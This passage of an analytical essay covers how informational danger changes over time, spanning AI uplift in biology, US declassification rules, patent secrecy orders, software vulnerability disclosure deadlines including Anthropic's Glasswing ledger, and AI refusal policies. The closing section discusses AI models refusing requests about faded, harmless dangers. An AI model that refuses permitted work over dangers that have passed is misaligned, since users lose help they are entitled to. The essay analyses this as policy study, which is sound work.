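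At the time, many people thought the effect was small because text conveys practical know-how poorly. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reread the participants' conversations for *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* and found that frequent wrong advice from the mid-2025 models was another cause. Models from 2026 gave more accurate advice on the same problems. If bad advice explains much of the 2025 result, a trial with current models could come out quite differently.

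Lack of practical experience may also be a weaker barrier than it appears. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that the simplest ways to misuse biology need only basic laboratory skills. Novices may also be the wrong people to test. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that users with some university training in biology may gain more from AI, because they ask more precise questions and can judge the answers.

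Hong and colleagues, however, supplied a working laboratory and its materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain. In October 2026, EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* reported that models tested by the UK AI Security Institute answered biology questions better than before but still struggled with a complete design task.

The evidence for uplift is therefore strong for work on a computer and uncertain for work in a laboratory. The laboratory estimate is also out of date, since the models tested are more than a year old and newer ones make fewer mistakes. That makes it an unreliable basis for a developer to decide that an old technical document is harmless.

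### Directions of change

| Information | Direction of danger | Main cause | What could change the direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Details of a patched software flaw | Often rises briefly, then falls, but rarely to zero | The patch reveals the flaw, then owners install it | A related flaw or a new exploit |
| How to steal a car that lacks an immobilizer | Rose after 2020, fell after mid-2023 | Popular videos, then fading interest and partial fixes | Another wave of videos |
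| A recipe that needs a controlled chemical | Falls, but can recover | Controls make the ingredients scarce | A new supplier, or controls on a rival method |
| A nuclear weapon design | Roughly constant | Physics does not change, and states guard the materials | Loss of control over the materials |
| The smallpox genome and methods for making related viruses | Rises | Vaccination ended and DNA synthesis became cheaper | Mass vaccination |
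| The 1918 influenza genome | Uncertain | Immunity lowers the danger while cheaper tools raise it | Better vaccines, or much cheaper tools |
| A weakness in widely used encryption | Jumps on discovery, then falls for new messages but lingers for recorded ones | Users can replace the encryption but not the stolen copies | Recorded secrets losing their value |
| Instructions that only skilled people could follow | Probably rises | AI models supply some of the missing skill | Effective safeguards on the models, or tighter control of materials |

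## How have governments set end dates on secrets?

The United States began putting time limits on secrets in 1961, when President Kennedy ordered that some classified information be declassified after 12 years. Later presidents cut the limit to six years, abolished it, and brought it back at 25. Every version of the limit let officials keep sensitive material secret for longer, and how freely they used that power often mattered more than the limit itself.

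Most of these rules come from presidential orders, not laws. *Security Classification Policy and Procedure* (Kosar, 2009) traces the practice to an order Franklin Roosevelt issued in 1940. An official who classifies a document marks it Confidential, Secret or Top Secret, depending on how much damage its release could do. Downgrading a document lowers its level, and declassifying it removes the protection.

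### Twelve years, then six, then no limit

Kennedy's order, which the American Presidency Project reproduces, sorted classified information into four groups.

| Group | Contents | What happened as time passed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Foreign governments' information, nuclear data, intelligence and cryptology | Nothing automatic |
| 2 | Extremely sensitive material that an agency head exempted item by item | Nothing automatic |
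| 3 | Material that needed some protection indefinitely | Down one level every 12 years, but never declassified |
| 4 | Everything else | Down one level every 3 years, declassified after 12 |

The 12-year limit therefore applied only to what officials left in Group 4. Arvin Quist, a research scientist who moved into classification work, describes the results in *Security Classification of Information*, a handbook from the early 1990s. John Foster, a former head of research at the Defense Department, told the Senate in 1974 that program managers had exempted material from the time limits because they had too few competent people to judge what still needed protection. An exemption was presumably the safe choice for a manager in doubt, who wouldn't get into trouble for keeping a harmless document secret.

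Another defense official, D. O. Cooke, testified in 1971 that automatic declassification had not cut the cost of storing secrets or given the public much information, and that at most it had helped historians. Cooke was judging early, because no document written after Kennedy's order was 12 years old yet.

Jimmy Carter tried a shorter limit. In his *Statement on Issuing Executive Order 12065* (1978), he said that the government classifies too much information and "classifies it too highly and for too long". His order set a general limit of six years. According to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Duration of original classification*, only agency heads and officials with the power to classify at the Top Secret level could set a longer period, and they had to determine that the reason for secrecy would last throughout that period. This made exceptions harder to get than under Kennedy, who had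 relied on managers to sort material correctly. Information that stayed secret for more than six years needed a review within 20 years, or within 30 if it came from a foreign government.

Ronald Reagan removed the limit in 1982. Under his Executive Order 12356, information stayed classified "as long as required by national security considerations". Officials set a date or event for declassification only when they could determine one. Otherwise they marked the document "Originating Agency's Determination Required", which kept it secret until the agency that produced it decided to declassify it. A defense official, A. F. Van Cook, welcomed the end of "artificial" limits that had taken the place of judgment.

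In practice, officials seldom specified when a secret should end. Quist reports in an appendix, *Classification Duration Based on the Probability of Unauthorized Disclosure*, that only 5% of original classification decisions in fiscal year 1991 included a date or event for declassification. Some of the other 95% must have concerned information whose future sensitivity nobody could predict. But many secrets have an obvious end, such as the date of a planned exercise, so it is hard to believe that all of the 95% lacked one.

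### Twenty-five years, with exemptions

Before 1995, most of the billions of classified pages that the US government had produced since World War II stayed secret indefinitely, according to *Can We Finally See Those Records?* (2013). Bill Clinton's order of April 1995 replaced Reagan's and introduced automatic declassification at 25 years. Agencies won repeated extensions, and the first automatic release came on December 31, 2006, when hundreds of millions of pages were due to be declassified at midnight, according to a New York Times article by Scott Shane, reproduced in Dayton Codebreakers' *The Story Declassified, 1995*. David (2007), in *Two Steps Forward, One Step Back*, called the program's success "mixed", although agencies were reviewing records that had sat in vaults for years and declassifying a fairly large share of them.

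Barack Obama's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) keeps the 25-year rule and adds later deadlines for exempted records.

| Stage | Rule |
|---|---|
| When an official classifies something | The official sets a date or event that will end the secrecy |
| 10 years | The default if the official cannot determine an earlier date or event |
| Up to 25 years | Allowed if the information is sensitive enough |
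| 25 years | Historically valuable records lose their protection, reviewed or not, unless an exemption applies |
| 50 years | Most exempted records lose it too, but not those that reveal human sources or key design concepts of weapons of mass destruction |
| 75 years | The rest lose it unless an interagency panel agrees to a longer period |

Nine exemptions apply at 25 years, covering intelligence sources and methods, weapons of mass destruction, cryptologic systems, advanced weapon technology, war plans, foreign relations, the protection of the president and other officials, weaknesses in important installations, and information that a law or treaty keeps secret. Several apply only while a condition holds. For example, war plans must "remain in effect", and weaknesses must be current. A description of a security gap at a power plant should therefore lose its exemption once someone closes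 the gap. The exemption for weapons of mass destruction has no such condition.

Under the order, if one agency's records contain another's secrets, the second agency usually has one to three years to object, depending on which office sends the request, before it loses its claim. Other provisions delay the end date. A new document that draws on several classified sources takes the latest of their end dates, and a block of related files is dated from its newest record.

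### Changes in 2025 and 2026

Obama's order still governed the system in August 2025, when the Information Security Oversight Office, which oversees classification, published its *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States*. White House talks on reform, which began in 2022, had produced no new policy. In September 2026, Lauren Harper wrote in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification* that the system was still run almost entirely by executive order, and she called on Congress to take over.

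The oversight office examined nine of the guides that tell staff what to classify and for how long. Eight had some defect, but only one failed to give proper dates or events for declassification. That is a great improvement on 1991, when only 5% of classification decisions had a set date or event, although that figure counted decisions rather than guides. Officials can also comply by writing "25 years" on everything.

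The shortage of reviewers that Foster described persists. In fiscal year 2024, the equivalent of 390 full-time staff across the government worked on automatic declassification. The last usable count of classification decisions, for 2017, was 58,501 original decisions and 49 million derivative ones, in which someone reuses information that is already classified. If those 390 people had to review one document for each derivative decision, each would have about 125,000 to review. The actual workload is smaller, because the 25-year rule covers only records of lasting historical value, but it still gives officials a reason to exempt whole series of files. Harper adds that releases can stall for decades while agencies refer records to one another.

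Presidents can also ignore the timetable and end a secret too early or too late. In 2025, the government released more records on Kennedy's assassination under a special order. According to the Mary Ferrell Foundation's *State of JFK Releases 2026* (2026), most had come out before with passages blacked out, and the new copies often revealed only the name of an agent or an operation. In July 2026, a former official warned that freedom to declassify at will could expose hacking methods and get people killed, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Trump says Pulte can declassify 'whatever' he wants*.

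### Why nuclear secrets have no clock

None of these time limits applies to Restricted Data, a legal category that includes the design of nuclear weapons and methods of separating uranium isotopes. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 governs it, and Carter's *Executive Order 12065* (1978) opened with an exception for that law. Restricted Data is "born classified", meaning it is secret from the moment it exists, without anyone deciding to classify it. Quist adds that it can stay classified forever.

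The Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the nuclear program in Kennedy's time, held that nobody could put a practical time limit on such information. Its opposition to his order is documented in a JFK Library folder, *Automatic downgrading and declassification of sensitive information, 1961-1963*. The position makes sense for bomb designs but is less convincing for everything else in the category. Quist thought that even technical secrets eventually lose their value because other countries make the same discoveries. He considered the timing of those discoveries too hard to predict, so officials review technical secrets periodically instead of giving them an end date.

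### Expiry dates and expiry events

An expiry date ends a restriction at a time fixed in advance, while an expiry event ends it when something specified happens. Quist's examples of events include the arrival of a shipment of nuclear material, whose route and timing are secret until then. With an expiry date, the secrecy could end too soon. If officials expected the shipment in March and set the secrecy to end in April, but the shipment was delayed until May, its route would become public before it left.

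Governments often set a weapon's secrecy to end when it is deployed, because an adversary can then watch it operate. Sometimes an event removes only part of the danger. The plan for a finished military operation no longer helps the enemy prepare for it, but it may reveal how the planners think. The routes of several past shipments may also show a pattern that helps an enemy predict the next one.

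Quist's example of an expiry date comes from the Department of Energy. When staff discover that they have sent out a secret document without a classification mark, they send the recipients a notice to mark it. The notice is secret because it identifies an unprotected document. Its secrecy usually expires after two years, on the assumption that recipients will by then have marked or destroyed every copy. Using an estimated date saves the trouble of checking each copy.

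Tying declassification to an event is risky because the event may never happen, or may happen without anyone noticing. If the government cancels a weapon, information marked "declassify after deployment" could stay secret forever. Obama's order guards against this by requiring most events to fall within 25 years. An agency that wants an exemption to keep information secret longer must generally name a date or an "independently verifiable" event.

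Foster argued in 1974 that there could be "no magic formula" for how many years to keep something classified, because the answer depended on advances in technology, the success of each side's spies and political developments, none of which follows a schedule. That is a good argument for tying declassification to events rather than dates. But someone has to watch for those events, and Foster had also said that agencies lacked the people to judge what still needed protection. A fixed date doesn't require anyone to keep watch, which is probably why the 25-year rule has opened so many records despite its crudeness.

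### Secrecy orders that expire every year

A renewable time limit might combine the advantages of both, because someone has to reconsider the restriction before it lapses. The United States has used such limits for decades under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, which lets the government stop the publication of a patent application that might harm national security. Each secrecy order lasts one year, and the government can renew it a year at a time (PolicyRisk, 2025, summarizing a Patent Office notice).

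The Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity* gives the Patent Office's counts:

| Fiscal year | In force at year's end | New | Rescinded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 5,915 | 45 | 8 |
| 2021 | 5,976 | 61 | 0 |
| 2022 | 6,057 | 87 | 6 |
| 2023 | 6,155 | 125 | 27 |
| 2024 | 6,471 | 356 | 40 |

From 2021 on, each year's total of secrecy orders exactly equals the previous year's total plus new orders minus rescinded ones. So unless the Patent Office counts lapsed orders as rescinded, no order in those four years expired at the end of its one-year term for lack of renewal.

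The government rescinded 73 orders in the four years, or about 0.3% of the orders in force at the start of each year. At that rate, the half-life of a secrecy order is

T = ln(2) / 0.003 ≈ 230 years

The government rescinded orders more often in 2008, ending 47 of about 5,000, but even at that rate half the orders would still be in force after about 73 years. Nobody expects them to last that long, and the figure only shows how slowly they now end. By comparison, Quist reports an estimate that some conventional weapon technologies become obsolete in about five years.

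Renewal therefore looks close to automatic, but the totals don't prove that officials renew without thinking, because agencies may choose inventions that will stay sensitive. Not every order imposes full secrecy, either. Of the 356 new orders in 2024, 145 were of a type based on export controls. Some orders last more than two decades before the government lifts them. One inventor filed for a patent on an ingredient of solid rocket fuel in December 1993 and received it in November 2015. The Federation of American Scientists (2015) could not tell why officials had kept that invention and others like it secret for so long, but saw no obvious abuse.

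Incentives probably influence the renewal of secrecy orders as much as the technology does. An agency that renews an order avoids any risk of blame, while the burden of waiting falls on the inventor, who has little say.

### How long secrets last anyway

An end date matters less if adversaries learn the secret first. In 1970, a Defense Department task force on secrecy, led by the physicist Frederick Seitz, thought classified information was unlikely to stay secure for five years. It considered one year a more reasonable assumption, because others might discover the information themselves or get it from a spy.

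Vannevar Bush, who had directed American military research in World War II, had rejected this kind of pessimism in 1948. He told a meeting of newspaper editors that the claim that no secret keeps for long "flies in the face of the facts". His example was wartime work on detecting submarines, which the United States had kept secret for years to its great benefit.

The task force gave an expert opinion and Bush chose a successful example, but neither side had measured anything. People who study leaks tend to miss the secrets that were kept, and those who remember a secret as well kept may not know whether a spy passed it on.

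Quist tried to be more systematic. He reasoned that the chance of a leak depends mainly on how many people know the secret. For deliberate betrayal, his formula is

P = k × N

where N is the number of people who know the secret and k is the chance that any one of them gives it to an adversary. From the number of Americans with security clearances who had been exposed as spies, he put k at about 1 in 100,000. A secret that 1,000 people know then has a 1% chance of betrayal. The formula breaks down for very large groups. For 100,000 people it predicts certain betrayal, whereas independent chances of 1 in 100,000 combine to about 63%.

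For accidental leaks, Quist multiplies N by several more factors, including how many messages each person sends, how often a message accidentally contains a secret and how likely a reviewer is to miss it. Suppose 1,000 people each write 20 supposedly harmless reports a year, and 1 in 10,000 of those reports contains a secret. That makes two reports with secrets a year. If reviewers catch 99% of them, one gets out every 50 years on average. Conversations are harder to control because nobody can review them in advance, and the number of possible pairs of speakers grows roughly with the square of N. Doubling a group from 10 people to 20 raises the number of pairs from 45 to 190. Quist suspected that project workers discussing their work in insecure places were a major source of leaks.

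Quist warned that his constants might be wrong by a factor of ten, and he did not say what period k covers. If k were a yearly chance, the half-life of a secret would be ln(2)/(k × N), which is about 69 years for a secret shared by 1,000 people and five years for one shared by 14,000. Bush and the task force could then both have been right, about secrets shared by different numbers of people. But the formula leaves out independent discovery, which can end a scientific secret even if nobody leaks it.

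### Are secrets getting shorter lives?

Peter Swire, a law professor who had served on a group reviewing US intelligence for the Obama administration, argued that they are. Swire (2015), in *The Declining Half-Life of Secrets*, writes that secrets which once survived for 25 or 50 years are now more prone to leak. In a preview for Just Security, he gives three causes:

- Computing makes leaks easier to spread and easier to piece together. Amateur astronomers can track spy satellites, and a leaker no longer needs a newspaper willing to publish.
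- Agencies depend on technologists who may not share their attitude to secrecy. Nobody Swire spoke to in the intelligence agencies called Edward Snowden, the contractor who leaked NSA files in 2013, a whistleblower. A leader at a large Silicon Valley company guessed that more than 90% of its employees would.
- Spying itself has become easier to notice. During the Cold War, agencies mostly listened from outside Soviet territory with the help of a few trusted telephone monopolies. They now break into devices that ordinary citizens also use, and the owners may detect them.

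These causes are plausible, and in Quist's terms the second would raise k. But Swire has no data on how long secrets lasted before or after the change. His starting point of 25 years is a legal deadline, and the 1970 task force thought most secrets got out long before that. Famous leaks are also weak evidence, because a government that keeps more secrets will have more leaks even if each secret lasts as long as before. Some secrets still last for decades. In September 2026, the Public Interest Declassification Board was still pressing for the review of two sets of records that the 9/11 Commission had compiled (*Declassifying High-Priority 9/11 Records*, 2026).

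Swire's half-life is the time until a secret gets out. It also differs from a hazard half-life, because the harm may begin only once the secret is out. His leading example is the theft of personnel records on 22 million US government employees and family members, which came to light in 2015. The theft ended the records' secrecy, but a foreign spy service could use them to identify or blackmail people for the rest of their careers. American rules partly reflect this difference, since under Obama's order a leak does not automatically declassify anything. Official confirmation can still help an adversary who has seen a leaked document but isn't sure it is genuine.

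## How do security researchers decide when to publish a flaw?

Many security researchers, when they report a flaw to a software maker, set a date on which the details will become public, whether or not the maker is ready. This reverses the default for government secrets, which tend to last because an official who extends one rarely gets into trouble for it. In November 2026, Google and Anthropic both announced that they would bring their publication dates forward, eventually from 90 days after the report to 30 for the most serious flaws.

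### From private report to publication

In coordinated disclosure, the finder reports the flaw privately to the maker, who then has a deadline to fix it. The maker confirms the flaw, then writes and releases a patch. The finder may wait a few more weeks before publishing the technical details so that owners can install the patch. If the deadline passes without a patch, the finder usually publishes anyway.

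Some people who find a flaw ask a coordinator to deal with the product's maker. The best-known coordinator is the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University. Its staff check the report, decide whether to take the case and then try to contact the maker, as CERT/CC describes in *An Overview of the Coordination Process*. They decline some valid reports because the flaw is minor or they lack the time.

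Project Zero (2019), a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, favors publishing the details of a flaw soon after the fix, because attackers can learn about the flaw from the patch anyway. Defenders seldom have time to study patches, but they can use the published details to test the patch or decide how urgently to install it.

### Three clocks

Under its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, CERT/CC publishes a flaw 45 days after it is reported, even if no patch exists, though staff negotiate other dates when necessary. CERT/CC (2000) announced this deadline in October 2000, and it still applies.

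Project Zero has changed its rules more often. From 2021 until November 2026, makers had 90 days to release a patch, and the team published details 30 days after the patch came out. Under Project Zero's *90+30 policy*, for example, a flaw patched on day 47 became public on day 77, and one patched on day 83 became public on day 113.

Silvanovich (2026) announced the replacement in *Policy and Disclosure* on November 13. Project Zero now publishes a flaw 90 days after reporting it, regardless of when or whether the maker releases a patch. The period falls to 60 days on February 2, 2027, and to 30 days on January 3, 2028. The team had already tried publishing on day 90 by default in 2020 (Willis, 2020), before it added the 30-day wait.

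Under the new rule, the longer a maker takes to release a patch, the less time its customers have to install it before the details come out. A maker that patches on day 47 gives them 43 days, while one that patches on day 83 gives them seven.

Anthropic's new deadlines apply to reports it sends from January 1, 2027. Earlier reports keep the old 90-day limit.

| | CERT/CC | Project Zero, since November 13, 2026 | Anthropic, from January 1, 2027 |
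|---|---|---|---|
| What starts the clock | The first attempt to contact the maker | The report to the maker | The report to the maker |
| Deadline | 45 days | 90 days, then 60, then 30 | 30 days for high and critical severity, 45 for the rest |
| Effect of an early patch | None automatically | None, unless the maker asks for earlier publication | Ends the deadline, with full technical details about 30 days later |
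| If attackers are already using the flaw | Usually earlier publication | 7 days, under a separate Google policy | 7 days, plus 7 on request |
| What extends the deadline | Changes to a standard or to the core of an operating system | Rare exceptions, such as some hardware flaws | 14 days for a maker close to a fix, or longer for software that is hard to update |

Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* is the most flexible of the three policies and the hardest to predict. In *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck pointed out a contradiction in the previous version. Anthropic aimed to share details at the deadline or when a patch came out, whichever came first, but also to wait 45 days after a patch. The new version keeps both rules and shortens the wait to 30 days. The rules are compatible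 only if Anthropic first publishes an outline and adds the full details later.

Since July 2025, Project Zero has also been testing early notices. Within about a week of reporting a flaw, it announces which maker received the report, which product is affected and when the deadline expires. Willis (2025) explains that many flaws are in components, such as chip drivers, that other companies build into their products. Those companies may not know that a fix is coming, and the notice prompts them to ask. It contains no technical details, but attackers can learn from it which product to examine.

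### Why have a deadline at all?

*Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (2008), by Ashish Arora, Rahul Telang and Hao Xu, models how long a coordinator should keep a flaw secret before publishing it. Once the coordinator sets this period, the software's maker decides when to release a patch. Secrecy protects users until the patch arrives, but the maker bears only part of the harm from attacks, so without a deadline the maker takes longer to release the patch than would be best for everyone. In the model, it is usually best to keep the flaw secret for a limited time.

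A simplified version with invented numbers shows why. Suppose an unpatched flaw causes an expected $1,000 of harm a day while it is secret, because attackers may find it on their own, and $25,000 a day once it is public. The maker bears a tenth of the harm. Working faster costs more, so the patch costs the maker $2.25 million divided by the number of days it takes. The maker releases the patch on the day that minimizes its own costs.

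| Deadline | Day of the patch | Cost of the patch | Harm from attacks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 150 | $15,000 | $150,000 | $165,000 |
| 90 days | 90 | $25,000 | $90,000 | $115,000 |
| 47 days | 47 | $48,000 | $47,000 | $95,000 |
| 30 days | 30 | $75,000 | $30,000 | $105,000 |
| Immediate publication | 30 | $75,000 | $750,000 | $825,000 |

For any deadline between 30 and 150 days, the maker patches on the last day. If *K* is the $2.25 million and *s* is the daily harm while the flaw is secret, the total is K/T + sT for a deadline of *T* days, which is lowest at

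T = √(K/s) = √2,250 ≈ 47 days

A deadline under 30 days would only do harm here, because the flaw would become public before the maker could fix it on day 30.

### Do deadlines speed up patching?

For more than a decade before Project Zero, Google's researchers let software makers set the timetable for fixing flaws. Makers took over six months to fix many flaws and never fixed others. Project Zero sets deadlines instead. By July 2025, after 11 years of this policy, makers had fixed 95.5% of the 2,131 flaws in the team's count before it published them.

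That figure includes flaws that makers fixed during a 14-day extension, available since February 2015. Of the 1,927 flaws since then, makers fixed 1,629 (84.5%) within 90 days and another 238 during the extension. Project Zero published the other 60 with no patch available. When makers missed the 90-day deadline, they fixed the flaw within the next two weeks 80% of the time, which suggests that they were working toward the final date. Google (2015) reported a similar share early on, when 85% of the first 154 fixes came within 90 days.

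Project Zero also cites one company that responded 40% faster over seven years and another that doubled how often it released security updates. Both examples favor the team's own policy, and the companies may have improved for other reasons. Project Zero acknowledges that some companies fix the flaws it reports before flaws that have no deadline. In that case, part of the improvement comes from delaying other fixes.

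The team's early-notice records give some idea of how makers would cope with less time. By November 3, 2026, the 90-day deadline had passed for 46 of the flaws it had reported that year:

| Time since the report | Flaws fixed, out of 46 |
|---|---|
| 30 days | 15 |
| 60 days | 21 |
| 90 days | 37 |

Makers fixed three more after day 90 and had not fixed the other six, five of which were in Google's own Android and Pixel products. At this pace, a 30-day deadline would have made two-thirds of the 46 flaws public before a fix existed. Makers would presumably work faster under a shorter deadline, but they would have to work much faster to meet it.

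A fix also doesn't protect users until it reaches their devices. The records list 57 fixed flaws from 2026, including recent ones, but only 11 have a date for when the fix first reached a user's device.

### Anthropic's ledger

AI can now find flaws faster than people can check them. In April 2026, Anthropic began Project Glasswing, which gives selected companies and open-source developers access to its Mythos model to search for flaws in important software. Anthropic also searches open-source software and reports the flaws it finds to each project's maintainers, who are often volunteers.

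Anthropic tracks these reports in a public ledger. Like the researchers who had to withhold the Megamos paper, it publishes a hash of each finding before the contents. Each entry initially shows only the hash and a date. Anthropic adds the finding's status and severity after sending the report, and names the project only when the disclosure period is over. Anyone can then check that the published details match the original hash.

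The ledger lets outsiders count overdue findings without learning where the flaws are. It is weaker evidence of when Anthropic found each flaw, because Anthropic takes the date beside each hash from its own records, and that date can be earlier than the day it calculated the hash.

Outsiders soon found overdue entries. In June, Garrity counted ten unpublished findings past the 90-day deadline and another 168 that would reach it within a month. By late July, more than 150 had passed the deadline unpublished, according to VulnCheck, and the ledger still had only its original 1,611 entries. Anthropic updated the ledger around the start of September.

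By November 2, the ledger had 7,349 entries. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reported VulnCheck's breakdown:

| Status | Findings |
|---|---|
| Marked fixed | 217 |
| Reported to maintainers, not marked fixed | 4,866 |
| Not yet reported | 193 |
| Duplicates | 1,654 |
| Withdrawn | 419 |

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) notes that the number of flaws marked fixed in the ledger had risen by only 15 since September. Anthropic's own dashboard, however, listed 629 patched flaws out of 5,087 reported. The two totals also differed in September, when Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found 202 fixes in the ledger and 421 on the dashboard. They may differ because the ledger doesn't mark a patched flaw as fixed until the waiting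 period after the patch ends.

Even 629 is only 12% of the reported flaws, but more than half of the reports entered the ledger after early September, so many maintainers may still have had time left. In *Glasswing*, Cornelißen (2026) compared VulnCheck's criticism with the dashboard and thought that part of the criticism held up and part rested on a misreading. He also noted that the ledger leaves out flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and patch in their own products.

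The quality of the reports is also in dispute. Outside security firms confirmed 94.2% of the 6,376 findings they reviewed. But Anthropic sent 3,225 findings to maintainers without that review, sometimes at the maintainers' request, and warns that these may include false alarms. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the file-transfer program curl, received 45 reports. Of the 34 that were public by early November, he had confirmed six as minor security flaws, rejected 19 as not security flaws, and not yet assessed the other nine. One project isn't enough to establish an overall error rate, but each false alarm takes time that a maintainer could have spent on a real flaw.

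Anthropic had not answered Poireault's request for comment when his article appeared on November 11. Five days later, Anthropic acknowledged in *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) that some high- and critical-severity findings were past the deadline and still unpublished. The company gave maintainers 30 more days before it would publish the reports. Zorz (2026) observed in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* that those flaws had already passed a deadline three times as long as the new one.

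Withholding any one of these flaws may have been safer, since publishing it would have helped attackers before a patch existed. But a deadline speeds up patching only if makers believe the finder will keep to it. If Anthropic lets the 30-day deadline slip as it did the 90-day one, the shorter period will achieve little.

### Shorter or longer?

Anthropic argues for a shorter disclosure period because a flaw one model can find is increasingly likely to be found by another. Silvanovich makes the same argument and adds that attackers with AI can turn a patch into a working exploit almost immediately. Secrecy therefore protects users for less time than it used to.

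The ledger contains some evidence of rediscovery. Maintainers had patched 18 of the flaws before Anthropic reported them, and the number of duplicates rose from two in September to more than 1,600 in November. But other defenders may have found those flaws first, and some duplicates may be the same flaw reported twice. VulnCheck had evidence of attacks on only two of the 442 published flaws it credited to Anthropic. Rediscovery by attackers, the kind that justifies a shorter deadline, is much harder to measure.

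The argument for a longer period is that maintainers have to handle more reports in the same amount of time. Project Zero now finds several flaws a week in products where it once found a few a year. Anthropic replies that models can help write the fixes, but *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D* (Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet) found that two leading models seldom fixed a flaw completely without changing how the program behaved. The study tested only six flaws, all complex, so the models may do better on simple ones. Maintainers still have to check AI-written patches.

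In the simplified model, rediscovery raises *s*, the harm while a flaw is secret, and overload raises *K*, the burden of patching quickly. If *s* quadruples, the best deadline falls from 47 days to 30. If *K* quadruples instead, it rises to 95. If both quadruple, it is 60 days, because the overloaded maker can't reasonably patch any sooner, even with the flaw public. AI therefore doesn't automatically make the best deadline shorter, and its effect may differ between a large company and a volunteer project.

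Project Zero chose to shorten its deadline in stages after consulting the makers that receive most of its reports. They worried that an immediate cut would expose users to unfixed flaws and lead makers to neglect more serious flaws reported by others. Some makers might also give up on a deadline they could not meet. Anthropic is shortening its deadline all at once, but it allows extensions, includes a suggested patch where it can, and agrees on a pace with maintainers before sending a large batch of reports.

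CERT/CC has kept its 45-day disclosure deadline, arguing that this is already hard for a large organization to meet and that less time "won't realistically help the problem". Writing for the software company Red Hat, Fox (2026) similarly argues in *Responsible disclosure in the age of Vulnpocalypse* that AI's speed should not override a process that depends on people and trust.

Google and Anthropic also disagree about whether to delay publishing the details of a flaw after it is patched. Silvanovich thinks a waiting period gives users a false sense of secrecy, because attackers can read the patch. Anthropic normally waits 30 days before publishing the full details. The WordPress attacks that began 90 minutes after a patch support Silvanovich's view of skilled attackers, but a delay may still hold back attackers who need the details explained.

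Project Zero and Anthropic also disagree about whether severity should affect the deadline. Severity doesn't affect how likely an attacker is to find a flaw, so Project Zero sets the same deadline for every flaw. But the expected harm also depends on how much damage an attack would do, which favors Anthropic's shorter deadline for serious flaws. In practice, severity is hard to judge. Among flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated by September, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. Anthropic generally defers to the maintainer, who can therefore gain 15 days by giving a flaw a lower rating.

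Project Zero's plan also weakens one of its own older arguments. It used to defend publishing unfixed flaws by arguing that there were few of them and that turning a report into a working attack took considerable skill. Shorter deadlines could leave many more flaws unfixed on publication day, and Silvanovich herself writes that AI has made exploiting them faster. The gradual schedule at least keeps the deadline at 60 days for 11 months, so Project Zero can see whether makers fix flaws faster before it cuts the deadline to 30 days.

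## How do AI refusal policies treat old information now?

Neither the rule on dangerous information in OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) nor Anthropic's *Usage Policy* sets a date or event after which its restrictions expire, and neither makes an exception for patched flaws or discontinued products. The *Model Spec* restricts what a model may write, while the *Usage Policy* restricts what people may do with Anthropic's products. Anthropic does set deadlines for publishing software flaws.

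### What the written rules cover

OpenAI's rule on information hazards addresses age only indirectly. OpenAI forbids models to give a precise recipe for methamphetamine and adds that "there is no exception for informational or historical questions". A model may still describe the drug in general terms and explain its dangers. Refusing old recipes makes sense for this drug, because large producers went back to a method that most had dropped in the 1980s.

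The rule is harder to apply to the disused door lock. Steps for opening a lock nobody uses arguably can't harm anyone, so a rule against harmful instructions wouldn't cover them. But the rule includes no guidance on how to tell when a danger has passed, so the model has to rely on whatever it learned in training.

Public availability isn't a factor in the rule either, though the first draft of the Spec, from May 2024, favored answering if the information was generally easy to find online, according to The Verge's *OpenAI's Model Spec outlines some basic rules for AI*. The current Spec requires models to withhold private personal data even if it is already online. It addresses uplift only indirectly, by banning details that could "amplify the risk of harm" and by allowing models to translate or summarize text the user already has.

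How a person asks can matter more than how old the information is. Under OpenAI's policy, a shopkeeper who asks for common shoplifting methods should get a list, while someone who asks how to get away with shoplifting should get a refusal. OpenAI accepts that a thief could pose as a shopkeeper, because withholding everything that could be misused would be impractical. It treats this as misuse by the person, which it can punish by acting against the account.

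Anthropic's policy depends more on permission. It bans finding or exploiting flaws in a computer system without the owner's authorization, and allows security research on systems that the researcher owns or has permission to test. A hobbyist may therefore exploit a flaw from 1998 on their own old computer, but not on a stranger's. The permission rule is a fairly good substitute for an age rule, because many people with an honest interest in old flaws have their own machines to practice on. Its weakness is that a model usually can't check who owns a machine.

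An owner's permission is not enough for the most severe harms. Anthropic bans the use of its products to design, make or acquire biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons, explosives, or their precursors. The ban applies equally whether or not a government has made the ingredients hard to get. However, Anthropic may agree to different restrictions with some government customers.

| | OpenAI's rule on information hazards | Anthropic's Usage Policy |
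|---|---|---|
| Severity | Covers everything from illicit acts to large-scale harm, and names weapons of mass destruction | Separate bans for weapons, critical infrastructure and computer systems |
| Public availability | Not a factor | Not a factor |
| Uplift | Indirect, through limits on detail | No test |
| Permission from an owner | Not a factor | Decisive for most computer security work |
| Age or patch status | No exception for historical questions | Not mentioned |
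| Discontinued products | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Review date | None | None |

Policies without a review date still change. Anthropic promises to update its policy as its technology and the risks change, and ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, has recorded five versions, the latest in effect since November 12, 2026. But a company that revises its policy when it notices a problem is more likely to notice new dangers than old ones that have faded, because a new danger may cause an incident that makes the news, while a needless refusal usually just annoys one person.

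### Wider access for verified professionals

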